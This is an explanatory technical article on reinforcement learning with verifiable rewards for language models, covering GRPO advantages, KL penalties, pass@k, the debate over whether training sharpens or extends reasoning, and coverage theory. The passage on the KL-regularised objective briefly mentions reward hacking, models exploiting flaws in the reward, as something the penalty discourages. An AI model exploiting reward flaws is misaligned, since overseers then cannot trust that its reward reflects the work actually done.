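# Why reinforcement learning after pretraining improves reasoning in language models: what theories of exploration and self-chosen curricula predict

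## What does reinforcement learning do to a language model, and what needs explaining?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model further after pretraining. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and a training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) calls RLVR the main tool behind recent gains in the reasoning of large language models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, these gains began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

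In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. In 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The only feedback was a score for the final answer and another for the format of the response. Theories of RLVR are attempts to explain how such limited feedback can produce large gains.

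### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. To produce a response, a program draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole response is a product:

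π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A next-token predictor is also a probability distribution over complete responses, because multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the response. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a response either as a series of decisions, each of which appends a token, or as a single draw from the distribution over responses. The second view loses little in RLVR, because appending a token has only one possible result and the reward comes at the end.

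A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ responses of 1,000 tokens, so a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would almost never find a correct solution to a hard problem. Pretraining concentrates the probability on a tiny fraction of these responses.

A chain of thought is the reasoning tokens that a model writes before its final answer. Like much of the theory, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalises a response as T tokens, the last of which is the answer. An outcome verifier is a function V that takes the prompt and the answer and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate on a problem, p, is the probability that its response ends in a correct answer.

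In practice, verifiers are simple programs. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI required the model to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, and compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Neither test checked the reasoning, so a faulty chain of thought that happens to reach the right answer receives full reward.

### The objective and the training loop

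The goal of RLVR is to find a model with a high expected reward,

J(π) = E[V(x, y)],

where the average runs over problems x from the training set and responses y from the model. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the average success rate. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems.
2. Sample several rollouts, meaning complete responses, to each problem from the current model.
3. Run the verifier on the rollouts.
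4. Change the model's parameters so that rewarded rollouts become more probable, and start again with the updated model.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 problems, or 512 in total. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

Step 4 faces an obstacle, since a verifier is a program with no derivative. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

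∇J = E[V(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, which we can estimate from a finite sample. A failed response has zero weight in this average. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on that problem, gives failures a negative weight and usually makes the estimate less noisy. This doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response.

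Many versions of the objective add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Writing π₀ for the base model,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))], with y drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and infinite if the new model can produce a response that the base model cannot. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 25% to 50% without changing the relative probabilities within the set of correct responses or within the set of wrong ones. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.75), or about 0.14.

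Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, take as their target the KL-regularised objective

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

in which a larger β ties the model more tightly to its starting point. The purpose, as Clay and colleagues explain, is to preserve fluent language and to discourage reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. Over all possible distributions, this objective has an exact solution: multiply the base model's probability for each response by exp(V(x, y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For a binary verifier, this multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 the factor is about 148, enough to turn a success rate of 1% into one of 60%. A response with probability zero under the base model keeps probability zero.

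In practice, training follows this formula loosely. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, while *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop the penalty altogether. With β this small, the formula's optimal model would almost always solve any problem that the base model has a realistic chance of solving. The formula leaves out finding those successes by sampling, which is much of the difficulty.

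### How GRPO scores a group of rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for the update. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and uses the estimate as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the language model itself. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a group of G rollouts has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

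A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the probabilities beyond a set range in one update.

If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 · 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages of the two correct rollouts sum to +3.46, and those of the six wrong ones sum to −3.46. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

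Mroueh (2025) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, in a group where a fraction p of rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). A correct rollout therefore has a larger advantage when fewer of the rollouts in its group are correct.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
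|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. The group with two successes then has advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a sound step in a failed solution less probable, along with the mistake, and makes a useless digression in a successful solution more probable. The algorithm needs many rollouts to separate the steps that help from those that just happen to appear in successful solutions.

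The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for theory. When all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's judgements change nothing. A problem with success rate p produces a group of G rollouts that are all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In practice, this wastes many rollouts. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before any reinforcement learning. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 51.4% of them.

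### Why rare successes matter

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this chance is 57% at a success rate of 10%, about 8% at 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. At a success rate of 1%, then, more than nine in ten groups provide no training signal. If the model never solves a problem, no number of rollouts will provide one.

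Learning also compounds, because an update on one success raises p and makes the next success easier to find. Two problems with similar starting rates can therefore end up far apart. Clay and colleagues observed something similar in a toy task that rewarded the model only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which began with a success rate of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but the researchers changed the starting rate directly as well. Models first fine-tuned to produce the quotation learned quickly, while models fine-tuned to avoid it did not learn at all.

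The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so progress on one problem could raise the success rate on another that gives no training signal of its own. There is little evidence of this on very hard problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a successful solution to it. The run was small, and longer training on more varied problems might give a different result.

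### Measuring success over several attempts

Because a low success rate and a success rate of zero have such different consequences, researchers often measure what a model can do in several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

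*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Three of the problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample, show where the difference comes from. With 100 samples, Codex is practically certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

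The true p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no success. With two correct samples out of eight and k = 4, it is 15/70, which gives an estimate of 0.79. The simpler formula with p = 0.25 would give 0.68.

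Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 10 the first scores 99.9% and the second scores 50%. Training can therefore improve one measure while leaving the other unchanged or lowering it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning contributes more directly to pass@1, while pass@k depends more on the scale of pretraining.

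### Exploration and its two costs

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. RLVR in its usual form explores only through the randomness of sampling. The model generates responses to which it already assigns high probability, and occasionally one happens to be better than usual. Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration. Active, or deliberate, exploration uses a rule, such as extra reward for novelty (an exploration bonus), to seek out responses that differ from those already seen.

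Exploration requires both generating responses and verifying them, and reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the other. Suppose a model tries algebra on a problem 99% of the time and always fails, and tries a counting argument 1% of the time and always succeeds. Passive sampling needs 100 rollouts on average to get the first success, and it sends each of them to the verifier. An algorithm that could recognise which method a response uses could keep generating until a second method appeared, then submit one response of each kind. The verifier would then check two responses instead of about 100, but the model would still have to generate about 100.

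Foster and colleagues measure data use by the number of reward queries and computation by the number of sampled responses. In plain GRPO the two numbers are equal, because every rollout goes to the verifier. Methods of deliberate exploration can verify fewer responses than they sample. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) select a varied subset from a large pool of responses before any verification, and they point out that this saves verifier calls but not computation. Which saving matters more depends on the task. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no effort, whereas an expert's judgement or a long run of tests may take far more time or money than generating another response.

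### The puzzle

Standard RLVR learns from successes that the model already produces by chance. A model that fails most of the time produces few of them, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold in DeepSeek-AI's experiment. General theory also gives little reason to expect such gains. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* cites earlier proofs that finding the best policy with limited memory is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient algorithm solves every instance. If RLVR works well on language models, it must be because of something particular about the models or the problems.

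Pretraining may explain why reinforcement learning works, since it determines which responses the model samples at the start. The question of coverage is how much probability the model must give to correct reasoning at that point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds no reasoning that the base model lacked. A theory has to predict when chance successes are frequent enough for training to work. It should also predict whether deliberate exploration, or a better choice of training problems, could extend the method to problems that the model now almost always fails.

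## Does it teach new reasoning or make existing reasoning more likely?

Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR only makes the base model's rare responses more frequent, an effect researchers call sharpening. Others argue that training can also help the model find solutions that the base model would almost never have found. These views are hard to distinguish experimentally because a base model that fails a hundred times may still succeed on the next attempt.

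### What sharpening means

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) formally defined sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They asked how a model can improve by training on its own output, without a verifier or other outside feedback. Such training cannot add information, but it can make the information already in the model easier to extract.

Their definition starts from a self-reward, a score for each response that depends on the base model alone. One example is the share of the model's samples that reach the same answer. Sharpening is any process that shifts the base model's probability towards responses with a higher self-reward. The theorems use the simplest choice,

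r(x, y) = log π₀(y | x),

so the ideal sharpened model always gives the base model's single most probable response, y*(x). A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, does not always produce y*(x). Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, while one continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a response with probability 0.06, but y*(x) starts with B and has probability 0.36. Finding y*(x) is NP-hard in the worst case, even though computing the probability of a given response is easy.

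The KL-regularised objective accepts a self-reward in place of the verifier. Its exact solution is then proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

At β = 0.5 the exponent is 3, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to y*(x).

Fine-tuning on filtered samples is a practical way to approach this limit. The base model writes N responses to each of n prompts, a program keeps the most probable response to each prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate those. The cost depends on

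C = E[1/π₀(y*(x) | x)],

the number of attempts that the base model needs, on average, to produce its most probable response. Suppose C is 100. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of prompts need more than 1,000 attempts on average. On each of the others, 3,000 samples miss y*(x) with a probability of at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The fine-tuning step also needs enough prompts to single out a good model from the class Π of models under consideration. Up to constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that

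C · log|Π| / (δε²)

samples suffice. For a fixed δ, no algorithm that draws the same number of responses to every prompt and reads off their probabilities can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning here that Π contains a model with the same distribution as the filtered responses.

Reinforcement learning on the self-reward also needs good coverage if it learns only from a fixed set of base-model samples. An online algorithm draws new responses as the model changes, and with an exploration bonus it can avoid the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues prove this for an algorithm called XPO. The proof requires y*(x) to be more probable than any other response by a fixed factor, and Π to have enough structure for XPO to learn about untried responses from those it has tried. In one example, the log-probabilities are linear in d features of the response, apart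 from a normalising term. The number of samples needed is then polynomial in d, while C can grow exponentially with d. XPO still finds only the response that the base model already makes most probable.

In experiments with small models, the gains varied widely. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 samples improved its accuracy over greedy decoding by about 19% on the competition problems in MATH, but by less than 2% on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K.

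RLVR differs from this setting because the verifier provides information that the base model may lack about which answers are correct. In the debate about RLVR, "sharpening" therefore means, more loosely, shifting probability towards correct responses that the base model could already produce.

### Trained models win with few attempts, base models with many

Yue and colleagues tested for sharpening by comparing pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and versions of these models that other groups had trained with RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They also ran experiments on mathematical questions about images and on programming.

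The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

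| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. On MATH500, pass@256 at step 150 was slightly higher than the base model's.

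The sets of solved problems overlapped heavily. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model 23, but the starting model had not solved one of the 20. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's responses, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

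Two problems are enough to make the curves cross. Suppose the base model solves one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02, and training changes these rates to 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average pass@k | Trained model's average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can't solve more than half of the problems, however many attempts it gets. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective with a verifier would also raise the success rate of 0.02, because it multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. If that rate falls to zero, the cause must be some way in which actual training departs from the exact solution, such as a loss of variety.

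### What the base model can rule out

The theoretical argument in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the base model's support, the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above zero. The paper's first theorem states that every correct response in the trained model's support was already in the base model's support, because a response with probability zero never appears in training and so never earns a reward. As k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the base model's.

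This theorem rules out nothing for real language models. A model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. Given unlimited attempts, the base model would therefore solve any problem that has a correct response within the permitted length. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small cut-off, such as 10⁻⁴. They call the correct responses with probabilities above the cut-off the empirical support.

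A second theorem limits how much probability one update can give to a response outside the empirical support. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the new probability is at most

γ + (1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2D)),

where γ is the share of deliberate exploration in the update, τ is a small threshold and D is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model. This bound is very loose. Even with no exploration, it drops below 10⁻⁴ only if D is less than about 5 · 10⁻⁹. Doubling a success rate from 25% to 50% takes a divergence of about 0.14. At the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek-AI used, the exponential factor alone is e¹⁰⁰⁰.

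A probability cut-off for single responses also works poorly for long reasoning, because even a typical response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Training depends on the combined probability of all correct responses, which is the success rate p. If p is 10⁻⁵, there is a 1% chance that 1,000 rollouts on the problem will include a correct response. The base model's limit therefore comes from finite sampling.

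*The Invisible Leash* bears on this practical limit because Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B with its base model. ProRL-1.5B had unusually long RLVR training on varied tasks, with measures to preserve exploration, such as periodic resets of the reference model. It averaged 45.6% accuracy on AIME 2024, against 31.2% for the base model. With 8,192 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, both models solved 1,349 problems, the base model alone solved another 59, and ProRL-1.5B alone solved another 3. On five benchmarks in other subjects, with 2,048 attempts per problem, the base model alone solved 76 problems and ProRL-1.5B alone solved 23.

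Some logic puzzles gave the opposite result. On the harder graph colouring tasks, for example, ProRL-1.5B reached nearly perfect pass@k, while the base model did poorly even with very many attempts. Prolonged training can therefore extend what a model solves in practice, though in mathematics this model stopped solving far more problems than it started solving.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

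When k is large, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models catch up at large k partly through faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. They propose CoT-pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought.

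They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

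Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained one. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, after excluding those that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These results conflict with the AIME results on CoT-pass@k. The manual checks cover smaller models and few problems, while the larger CoT-pass@k comparison depends on the accuracy of an automated judge.

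Wen and colleagues also prove that a reward for answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Let c be the share of responses with sound reasoning, a the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

- (1 − c)(a − b)/σ for sound reasoning, and
- −c(a − b)/σ for unsound reasoning.

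With c = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. The update therefore favours sound reasoning whenever a is greater than b. The researchers accept that this condition can fail, for example when a bias from pretraining leads to right answers for the wrong reasons. The theorem also applies only if the samples already include sound reasoning, so it is equally compatible with sharpening and the opposing view.

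In the ICLR version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and state that RLVR can extend the reasoning boundary in both mathematics and programming. Programming is a useful test because a program rarely passes all its unit tests by luck. The evidence from programming is mixed, since Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on programming benchmarks as in mathematics.

### How firm is the crossing?

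Both sides of this debate assumed that the curves really cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossing. Yang instead required statistical evidence, across all values of k at once, that the trained model was better at some small k and worse at some larger one.

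Of nine public models with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one passed the test for a crossing. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four of the models behind the original finding, all of which had curves that visibly crossed. Failing the test does not prove that there is no crossing, because the tests often had too few problems to detect a small one.

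The response limit can also create or hide a crossing. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by RLVR, showed no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of the trained model's, and most unfinished responses count as wrong.

Yang confirmed crossings for DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Each model fell behind its base model between about 11 and 63 attempts. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss at up to 128 attempts. The crossing therefore occurs in some models but is not a general rule of RLVR.

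The losses were concentrated in a few problems. For each of the two smaller models, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success in 128 attempts to none. Without those 33, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. Training raised the success rate on other hard problems, sometimes from the same starting rate as on a problem that was lost. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

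One possible explanation is how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training squares the base model's probabilities and rescales them, as sharpening towards the most probable response does at β = 1. Take two problems, each with a single correct response of probability 0.1. If the remaining 0.9 is spread equally over 90 wrong responses, squaring raises the success rate to 53%. If a single wrong response has probability 0.9, squaring lowers the success rate to 1.2%. The verifier's reward counteracts this fall, but only when the model still samples the correct response. Consistent with this explanation, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the two models' responses to the problems they had lost.

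Yang also trained versions of a small model in different ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained by GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096 attempts, a margin within statistical error. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems by the end. Like distillation, fine-tuning on reference solutions brings in reasoning from outside the model, which may explain the difference.

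### Problems that become solvable

Newer studies support the view that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more likely on problems of moderate difficulty. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. But its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so this test was unlikely to reveal new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the distribution of outputs rather than the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

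A harder test is whether a trained model can solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tests this with a synthetic task. On its hardest problems, solutions made of basic steps tend not to fit within the length limit. The base model had no practical chance of solving these problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions improved performance faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then levelled off. Such fine-tuning is the most direct way to amplify existing successes, so its early plateau suggests that reinforcement learning did more than amplify them.

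*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. The chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Practice on shorter problems could produce that improvement without teaching any new kind of step, and the model would then regularly reach complete solutions that it almost never reached before.

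Some of the clearest evidence on realistic tasks comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 test problems within 256 attempts each. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.3%. The model then solved 33 problems it had not solved before, and failed on 1 that it had solved earlier. It also solved more problems with 8 attempts at each than it previously had with 256.

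*KARL* (2026) reports gains for a model that answers questions by searching documents. Of the questions that had required the longest searches and that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, more than 20% became at least partly solvable. This is weaker evidence, because a model with a 5% success rate on a question fails it 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The questions also came from the training set. The same caution applies to *PRISM* (2026), in which an 8-billion-parameter model gradually learned to solve programming problems on which its measured success rate had been zero.

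A model can make such gains even if its pass@256 falls, because pass@256 is an average and some problems can improve while others get worse. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some initially unsolvable ones became solvable, while a growing number of others became unsolvable. The training objective may matter too. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective from GRPO's solved every problem that the base model and a GRPO-trained model solved, plus three more. Its solutions to those three had low probability under the base model.

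Together, the experiments support the view that sharpening explains most early gains in mathematics, but not that it limits what RLVR can do. Most of them used open models with at most 32 billion parameters because, as Wen and colleagues note, RLVR is expensive to run. The strongest systems are much more capable. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that models have proved long-open conjectures. Such results do not separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of scale and search. Separating them would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts.

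## How likely must correct reasoning be before training starts?

Whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing reasoning or extends it, training starts from correct responses that the base model happens to sample. Coverage measures how much probability the base model gives to such responses. With p(x) as the success rate on problem x, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of attempts that the base model needs for its first success:

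C = E[1/p(x)].

They call C the response coverage, and a smaller value is better. It has the same form as the C in the sharpening theorem, with all correct responses in place of the single most probable one. A few very hard problems can dominate C. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 on half of the problems, 0.1 on 49% of them, and one in a million on the remaining 1%. Then C is about 10,006, of which the hardest 1% of problems contribute 10,000.

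### The worst-case ratio and the coverage profile

More general definitions compare the base model π₀ with a target policy π*, a distribution over responses that we would like the trained model to match. Both of the basic definitions use the density ratio

W(x, y) = π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

A ratio of 50 means that the base model gives a response one fiftieth of the probability that the target policy gives it. The worst-case density ratio, often called the coverage coefficient, is the largest value of W over all problems and responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a finer measure, the coverage profile:

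Cov_N(π* ‖ π₀) = the probability that W(x, y) ≥ N, with y drawn from the target policy.

The profile is the share of the target policy's responses that the base model makes at least N times too rare. Again, smaller is better. Take one problem with three possible responses:

| Response | Target policy | Base model | Ratio W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.899 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.100 | 4 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 |

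The worst-case ratio is 100. The profile is 0.5 at N = 4, because both B and C have ratios of at least 4. It is 0.1 at N = 10 and zero for any N above 100. If the base model gave C a probability of one in a million instead, the worst-case ratio would rise to 100,000, but the profile at N = 10 would still be 0.1.

For RLVR, a natural target policy is the base model restricted to its correct responses. If p(x) is the base model's success rate on problem x, this restriction multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1/p(x), so W equals 1/p(x). The worst-case ratio is then 1/p(x) for the hardest problem, and Cov_N is the share of problems with a success rate of 1/N or less. If Cov_100 is 0.2, the base model has a success rate of at most 1% on a fifth of the problems.

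Other target policies can make coverage look much worse. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives about 21,000. A target that writes one style of proof may therefore have a huge ratio even on a problem that the base model often solves in other ways. Chen and colleagues also define an answer-level profile that compares only the probabilities of final answers, which is enough for tasks where the reasoning itself does not matter.

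### Why coverage decides whether Best-of-N works

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. With an outcome verifier as the reward, its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work.

Sufficiency means that Best-of-N does nearly as well as the target policy if the profile is small. Take a threshold M and a tolerance ε, and draw N ≥ 2M · ln(1/ε) samples. As long as Cov_M is at most one half, the expected reward of Best-of-N falls short of the target's by at most

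Cov_M(π* ‖ π₀) + ε.

With a yes-or-no verifier, ignoring the target's responses with ratios of M or more lowers the target's success rate by at most Cov_M. If the target solves a given problem with one of its other responses with probability q, the base model solves it with probability at least q/M per attempt. All N attempts therefore fail with probability at most exp(−Nq/M), which is at most ε^(2q). The remaining shortfall is at most q − 1 + ε^(2q), which is at most ε² for any q between 0 and 1. In the example with three responses, M = 10 and ε = 0.01 require 93 samples, and the total shortfall is at most 0.11 whichever responses the verifier accepts.

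To show necessity, suppose a verifier accepts only responses with ratios of at least 2N. The target policy succeeds with probability Cov_2N. Each draw from the base model succeeds with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so N draws together succeed at most half as often as the target. With N = 50 in the example, the verifier accepts only C. The target produces C 10% of the time, while 50 samples from the base model include C 4.9% of the time.

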